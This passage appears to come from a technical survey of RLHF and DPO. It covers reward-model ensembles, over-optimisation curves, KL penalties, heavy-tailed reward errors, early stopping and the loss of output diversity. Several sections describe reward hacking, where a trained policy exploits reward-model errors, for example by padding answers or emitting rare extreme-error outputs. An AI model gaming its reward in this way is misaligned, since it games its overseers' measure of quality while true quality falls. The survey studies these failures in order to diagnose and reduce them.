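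Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not correct errors that all their members shared. In RLHF for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them, yet the ensemble and several of its members did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the post, while summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

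*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as reward models are added to an ensemble, the policy approaches the one that is ideal for their average reward, including any error they share. Suppose each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of 0.5. Averaging five models cuts the independent error to 0.45, but the shared error stays at 0.5 however many models are added.

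### Training reward models to ignore wording

Explicit reward models are less sensitive to wording than implicit ones, but they are still sensitive to it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate. In the mathematics pairs, swapping the boxes and the "Answer" headings lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a score, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so that benchmark may not identify the best model.

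They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is now the score that human raters gave a response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is

( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²,

where α sets the importance of consistency. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the changes.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
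|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The new training reduced the drop in accuracy in all four parts and raised accuracy on altered pairs in three of them. On safety, the drop shrank only because the model had become worse on the original pairs. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but it hardly changed on harder chat (6.6 to 6.4) and rose on mathematics and code (4.9 to 5.5). The loss from the other changes, which were not included in training, shrank in all four parts.

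Wu and colleagues also used the two reward models to choose among 64 samples from a policy and to choose answers for further SFT. The new reward model led to better answers in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. The judge was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so its biases may have affected both the training and the result.

Similarly, DPO can be trained on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in some irrelevant cue such as length. Each tie is counted twice, once with each response as the preferred one. This makes the loss lowest when the margin is zero, so the model learns that the cue should not matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites Moya and colleagues, who found that DPO comes to rely on a cue for two reasons: preferred responses have more of it on average, or it tends to occur together with real quality. They also show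 that training on ties reduces this reliance overall. Because ties take effort to collect, *Selective Tie Learning* proposes estimating how much each available tie would reduce the reliance and training only on the most useful ones. The developer must know which cue to look for.

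## Over-optimisation: quality that rises and then falls

A reward model's errors do little harm while the policy produces answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and some answers score highly only because of the errors. The policy's answers therefore tend to improve at first and then get worse, while their reward model scores keep rising. Researchers often relate this over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

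### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the decline requires judging true quality at many points in many training runs, which would be very expensive with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and compared the proxy and gold scores during optimisation.

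The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, its gain over the starting policy followed

R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d ), where d = √KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain develops as follows:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
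| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At d = 8 the policy is already worse than it was at d = 2, and beyond d = 12.2 it is worse than before training. The peak is always at d = exp(a/b − 1), so its position is very sensitive to b. Larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.09.

The formula is an empirical fit with no derivation. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small changes to the policy. For best-of-n sampling, they found a slightly different formula, R(d) = d · (a − b · d). They chose it from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

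More preference data raised the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Running four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

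Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a proxy score one point higher then raises the expected gold score by half a point, so this noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

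The experiment uses the gold model in place of human raters, which limits what it can show. Because both are reward models, the proxy and the gold model may make similar mistakes, in which case the proxy would agree with the gold model more than with human raters. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### The same curve without a reward model

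DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its policies over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for DPO, IPO and SLiC in experiments on Reddit summaries. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as lower values of β let the policy move further from the reference model. They saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues.

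How early and how badly the policies declined depended on the settings:

- **β:** With a low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached their best win rate after a quarter of a single pass through the data. They then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.
- **Model size:** At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and it over-optimised almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline.
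- **Loss:** DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO, with its fixed target margin, stayed closer to the reference model. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' law also fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the experiments give stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they do for any particular formula.

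*RePO* (2025) reports that quality also rises and then falls in newer models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, but it varied how strongly the method filters the training pairs. Moderate filtering improved the models, while heavy filtering made them worse. The paper interprets this as over-optimisation, though heavy filtering might also hurt the models by leaving them too little to learn from.

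### How this differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples, and its loss on held-out examples usually rises as a result. Over-optimisation can happen without that rise.

| | Loss on training pairs | Loss on held-out pairs | Quality of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful training | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Over-optimisation without overfitting | Falls | Falls | Falls |
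| Overfitting | Falls | Rises | Often falls |

The middle row matches what Chen and colleagues saw with Pythia 2.8B, whose win rate fell while the held-out loss was still falling.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes the decline under DPO to overfitting the training set. It argues that reward over-optimisation can't arise because DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses. The timing of the decline makes overfitting unlikely to be the whole explanation. During the first pass, the model trains on each pair only once, so it can't be learning individual pairs by repetition. The policies that peaked after a quarter of a pass had not yet been trained on most of the data.

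Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the flawed measure is the score on a finite set of examples. More examples fix that flaw, but they don't fix a measure that would differ from the goal even with unlimited data. For example, training may reward a model for ranking fixed pairs of answers correctly, while users want it to write good new answers. Both problems can affect the same training run, especially one that makes several passes through the data.

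### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one from a very simple model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026).

Their model has a large stock of possible responses. Each has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response usable with probability p, so p measures how much the usable responses to different prompts overlap. Someone chooses M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or the future prompt, and collects a preference for each pair. The policy then sees the prompt and the preferences and picks a response. If its KL divergence from a policy that ignores rewards is at most K, its average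 gain in reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term inside the minimum comes from the KL budget. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K). The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are usable for the new prompt, and the preferences carry no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The expected value of the best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

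The table gives the KL budget, in nats, beyond which the bound stops rising. Nats are the units of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms.

| Comparisons, M | Overlap, p | Largest useful KL budget | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 0.001 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 1.9 nats | 2.0σ |

Ten times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 17%. Moving further from the reference model than the data support adds nothing, even for a perfect method, and may make the answers worse if the reward model is imperfect. This bound on the gain predicts only that quality will level off.

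Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed method can come within a constant factor of the bound, but their proof requires p · √(2M) to be at least 4. At p = 0.001, that means at least 8 million comparisons, so a real method might fall well short of 3.6σ in the first row of the table.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They then used each proxy to select among these responses with varying amounts of optimisation, and recorded the highest average gold reward. The table shows how well four formulas, each with two free constants, fitted the results for ten versions of the smallest proxy, trained on different amounts of data.

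| Gain grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted slightly better when the labels were free of noise, and the difference was statistically significant. The formula still fitted even though the gold rewards didn't follow a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, use human preferences or measure p.

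The overlap p matters most for unseen prompts. The model uses a single value of p for all prompts, but p could be lower for prompts that share few good answers with the training prompts. Because p and M appear in the bound only as the product pM, dividing p by 100 has the same effect as throwing away 99% of the comparisons. In the last row of the table, this cuts the useful KL budget from 6.4 to 1.9 nats. A policy trained to the best point for familiar prompts would then be past the useful limit for unfamiliar ones.

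This prediction comes from a simple model, and the experiments on the hump don't test it. The 128 test prompts were new, but they came from the same collection of chatbot requests as the training prompts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues likewise tested their summarisers on held-out posts from the same dataset. To test the prediction, researchers would have to trace separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt and see whether the curve for unfamiliar kinds peaks earlier.

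### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength changed how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

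*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* likewise links smaller penalties to more exploitation of the reward model. These findings are compatible with the earlier one, because a penalty can keep a policy from going past its peak without raising the peak. A policy trained without a penalty might have done as well if training had stopped in time. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* also found that the penalty became unnecessary when the reward model was pessimistic, meaning it was trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

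Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which the penalty fails completely. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and consider errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but no more utility than that model.

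Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally writes an answer with an enormous error. If it writes an answer with an error above t with probability 10/t, this raises the average reward by at least 10, however large t is. The table compares the KL divergence when the reference model writes such answers with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

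| Error, t | How often the policy writes such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in reward for an ever smaller penalty by making the errors rarer and more extreme. With a light tail, the penalty for that increase stays close to 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the ideal policy's utility without limit, with no later fall.

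The proof for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training would produce them. In the last row of the table, the reference model writes a suitable answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so a policy that learns from its own samples would be very unlikely to sample one. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both increase during training.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to interpret. Because sampling rarely reaches extreme values, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average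 of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might have found worse errors, but these results don't suggest that a policy could get large rewards for a small KL penalty.

If reward models have light tails, something else must cause the hump. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are not independent, since the features that win undeserved reward may themselves make an answer worse. Even errors that are light-tailed and average out to zero can block progress if they depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on answers with a quality between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher scores then picks answers from this middling range almost every time, so the quality of the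 chosen answers levels off at 1 although much better answers exist. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its assumptions lead to 1.)

Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by limiting the reward to a fixed range. But if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, the limit also removes real differences between outcomes. A trading program with clipped rewards, for instance, would get the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one. Capping the KL divergence doesn't rule out the catastrophic case, because the policies that cause it hardly move from the reference model.

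Another option is to measure the distance differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for any order α above 1 is

1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y | x)^α / π₀(y | x)^(α − 1),

where the sum runs over all responses. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to responses that have become much more probable. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.002, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 16.1. Rarer and more extreme errors therefore become more expensive. In experiments, higher orders kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. But Zhang and colleagues created the extreme rewards themselves, by distorting scores or attacking the reward model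 with chosen tokens. Their results show that the penalty works against heavy tails without showing that ordinary RLHF has them.

### Changing the penalty during training

A fixed β treats every pair and every stage of training alike. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair. The method estimates how clearly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly lower or higher β. This needs no extra training, because the method approximates the lower-β policy by moving the current policy's token scores slightly further from the reference model's, and the higher-β policy by moving them slightly closer. If the preferred response's lead grows steadily as β falls, the method lowers β for that pair. If the lead grows steadily as β rises, the method raises β, and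 otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

The table compares it with fixed-β DPO and two other adaptive methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. β-DPO sets β for a whole batch, and this version of TR-DPO gradually moves the reference model towards the policy. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. All figures are win rates in per cent.

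| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. On Mistral 7B, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.8% to 35.6% but raised the Arena-Hard score only from 16.3% to 17.2%.

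A method might raise benchmark scores by moving the policy further from the original model, so better scores don't show that it reduces over-optimisation. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues with four starting values of β and compared win rates with the KL divergence from the original model. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy. TR-DPO moved further from the original model than either method, and its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL divergence.

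It is less clear why adapting β helps. β-DPO raises β for pairs with a wide margin between the implicit rewards. ε-DPO tends to do the opposite, raising it for pairs with a narrow margin. Both still score higher than DPO. Either the choice of pairs matters less than the methods' designers believe, or the benefit comes simply from varying β.

Replacing the reference model during RLHF raises a similar puzzle. Each stage of training ideally multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next stage, then after k stages the total factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single stage with the weaker penalty β/k. Resetting the reference model should therefore produce the same final policy as that single stage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resets gave about the same proxy reward as a single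 stage but a significantly higher true reward. The paper concludes that the path training takes must matter as well as its theoretical endpoint.

### Refreshing the reward model

If the policy has moved to answers the reward model can't judge, the developer can collect new preferences on those answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the gain becomes

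R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d + b · log k ).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, one round of d = 8 gives a gain of 1.35, while four rounds of d = 2 give 5.78. The formula implies that more rounds always help, which can't be right for very short rounds, where the formula is doubtful. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

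### Knowing when to stop

A developer can avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but the peak is hard to find because the reward model's score keeps rising past it. For DPO, the loss on held-out pairs doesn't reliably show where the peak is either, as Barla and colleagues also warn, so the developer has to generate answers at regular intervals and have a judge or a benchmark score them.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates this for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. It monitors each job's benchmark scores and stops the job when they indicate over-optimisation. In a simulated mix of healthy and over-optimised runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised, and it wrongly stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. On workloads with a lot of RLHF, it cut wasted computation by 22%. Two simpler rules did worse. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended far too many healthy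 runs, and waiting for the loss to level off caught only about half as many over-optimised ones. The method has not yet been tested on real training runs, whose scores may be noisier than simulated ones.

Early stopping also depends on which prompts the developer uses for the check. If quality on unfamiliar prompts peaks earlier, as a lower p would imply, a developer who checks only familiar prompts will stop training too late for the unfamiliar ones. Including several kinds of prompt that the preference data lack would reveal this, though the developer might then have to choose between the best policy for familiar prompts and the best one for unfamiliar prompts.

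## Why preference training narrows the range of outputs

Preference training affects the variety of a model's answers as well as their quality. Output diversity is how much those answers differ, either when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly (per-input) or when it answers different prompts (across-input). Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds, but reduced per-input diversity more. Part of this loss follows from the training objective, so it would occur even with perfect optimisation.

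### The odds between two answers

The ideal policy for RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the rescaling:

π⋆(y₁ | x) / π⋆(y₂ | x) = π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) · exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β ).

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. The ideal policy gives it 88% of the pair's combined probability at β = 0.05 and over 99.9% at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the ideal policy makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

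Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Its average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of individual responses, so a mixture of responses can never score higher than the best one in it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and describes it as a flaw in the objective, separate from any flaw in the reward.

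*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference model could write. The penalty therefore rules out collapse in the strictest sense, but a response's probability could still be so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that nobody would ever see it.

### Good answers that score the same

When a program checks the answers, it usually gives every correct one a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The exponential in the odds formula is then 1 for any two correct answers, so the odds between them are the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes A 93.7% of the time and B 6.2%. A is still 15 times as likely as B, and lowering β would not change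 that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want every good answer to have a high probability. "Collapse" is a strong word for it, though, since B is now three times as likely as before and the policy has lost only wrong answers. The objective preserves A's advantage over B in the reference model without increasing it.

If the rarer answer also has the higher reward, β decides which of the two the policy favours. They become equally likely when

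β = (difference in reward) / (difference in reference log-probability).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. Under the formula, the policy switches to preferring the rarer answer when β falls below 0.25 / 1.90 = 0.132. In the simulation, the preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10. The table gives each answer's share of their combined probability under the ideal policy.

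| β | Commoner answer | Rarer, better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 87% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |

The mixture of answers is most even at an intermediate penalty strength β. The β at which the model switches from favoring one answer to favoring another differs for each pair of answers, so no single β can keep all good answers common.

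### Reversing the KL divergence

The penalty in RLHF is KL( π ‖ π₀ ), often called the reverse KL divergence. Textbooks describe minimising it as "mode seeking", meaning that the fitted distribution settles on one peak of the target. Minimising the forward divergence, KL( π₀ ‖ π ), is said to make the fitted distribution cover all the peaks, so switching to it looks like an easy way to keep outputs varied.

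GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for two reasons. The textbook contrast applies when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target, which is much less of a concern for a large language model. The choice of penalty also changes the target itself. With a forward penalty, the ideal policy is

π(y | x) = β · π₀(y | x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the probability again concentrates on the top-scoring answers.

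The two penalties differ a good deal in how fast this happens. For the two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, the better one gets these shares:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95% |

At β = 0.01, the slightly worse answer appears about once in 21 attempts under the forward penalty, but only once in 22,000 under the reverse penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither penalty guarantees variety, but the choice between them matters more in this example than they suggest in their summary.

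### Changing the reward to keep rare answers

Since the odds depend on both the reward and the reference probability, a developer can adjust the reward to cancel the reference model's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves the reward alone for any answer below a quality threshold. Among the answers above the threshold, it finds the one that the reference model considers most likely, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

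r(x, z) + β · log( π₀(z | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

In the example with A and B, this adds 0.1 × log 15 = 0.27 to B's reward, so the ideal policy produces the two equally often.

In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In many MARA runs, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often. Qwen3-1.7B was then trained on real user requests with a reward model, and ten answers were sampled for each prompt in a separate test of creative requests. GRPO and RLOO are ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

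| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer out of ten | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with the forward penalty had the best score and the largest number of distinct answers. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so its lead over the untrained model in distinct answers is uncertain. MARA did not improve the last measure, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of the answers. Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little loss for MARA to reverse.

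MARA also removes some protection against errors in the reward model. An answer with a low reference probability may be unusual but good, or it may be strange text that the reward model scores too highly. MARA raises the reward in both cases, so it depends on the reward model being accurate for unusual answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy gives it, which makes rare outcomes worth more. Training then leads to probabilities proportional to reward, so two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would get 53% and 47%. With this reward, β only sets a compromise between these proportions and the reference model.

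### Raters who prefer familiar text

Equal rewards preserve the reference odds, but raters may not reward equally good answers equally. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that people favour text that feels familiar, as psychologists have found in other settings. The paper uses the reference model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and writes the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y | x),

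where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( true quality / β ).

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above one, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model writes them 60% and 40% of the time. If α is four times β, the power is five. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010. Rescaled to add up to one, these mean the ideal policy writes the jokes 88% and 12% of the time. A perfectly accurate model of the raters would not prevent this, because the bias is in the ratings.

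To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in typicality raised the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

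These estimates do not fit directly into the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If two 100-token answers differ in log-probability by an average of 0.2 per token, or 20 in total, then with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a bias based on the average multiplies the odds between them by about 3, while a bias of the same size based on the total would multiply them by more than 10⁴⁹. The measured bias therefore supports only moderate sharpening.

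It is also unclear how much of the effect is bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be both more typical and more helpful. The researchers also checked four other preference datasets, including one with labels from GPT-4. Five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This shows that labelers tend to prefer typical responses, but not whether they do so because the text is familiar or because the answers are better.

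The paper's remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. Even if the model always gives its most likely reply, that reply is now a list, which can contain varied jokes. When several models continued poems, the average diversity score was 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for plain lists and 21.9 for lists with probabilities, so the list itself accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Quality changed little.

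*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers to each simple question, a plain request for all answers reached 92.4% coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. Both papers suggest that a model can still produce answers it rarely gives by default, regardless of why they are rare.

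### How a narrow majority takes over

Raters also disagree, but a single reward represents them all. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A, 45% prefer answer B, and the reference model writes them equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher than B's. The ideal policy then writes A 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. At low β, the answer that almost half the raters prefer nearly disappears.

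Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this kind of amplification with questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. They trained Llama 3.1 towards one side of each of six values, then towards the other. The table shows how often models trained with RLHF chose the trained side on new questions. An untrained model would average 50% across the two directions.

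| β | Choice of the trained side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.01 and below | 86–96% |

A weaker penalty made the trained side more dominant, as the formula predicts. But the labels in these runs all favoured one side, so the results show the effect of β and do not directly test a 55% majority. The percentages also compare the probabilities of two answer letters, which together got less than half of the trained models' probability on average. Answers in the models' own words moved in the same direction, from 4.4 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

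The narrowing spread to unfamiliar prompts. After SFT towards one side, Llama 3.1 chose that side on 99% of questions about work and family, which the training questions did not cover. It also became hard to steer, following instructions to answer from either side on 88% of questions before training and 0.9% afterwards. Steerability fell much less without fixed options. When told to argue for the opposite side in its own words, the model usually still leaned towards that side. Dierking and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO also made models harder to steer, and that the effect was larger with a weaker penalty.

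*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the excess weight on majority opinions to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the reward term. The disagreement is partly about wording. The KL divergence has two parts:

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = −H(π) − E[ log π₀(y | x) ],

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The first part favours varied answers and the second favours answers that the reference model finds likely. A single β controls both, so a developer who lowers it to gain reward also gives up variety. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes separate weights. With weight a on entropy and b on the other part, the ideal policy is proportional to

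π₀(y | x)^(b/a) · exp( r(x, y) / a ).

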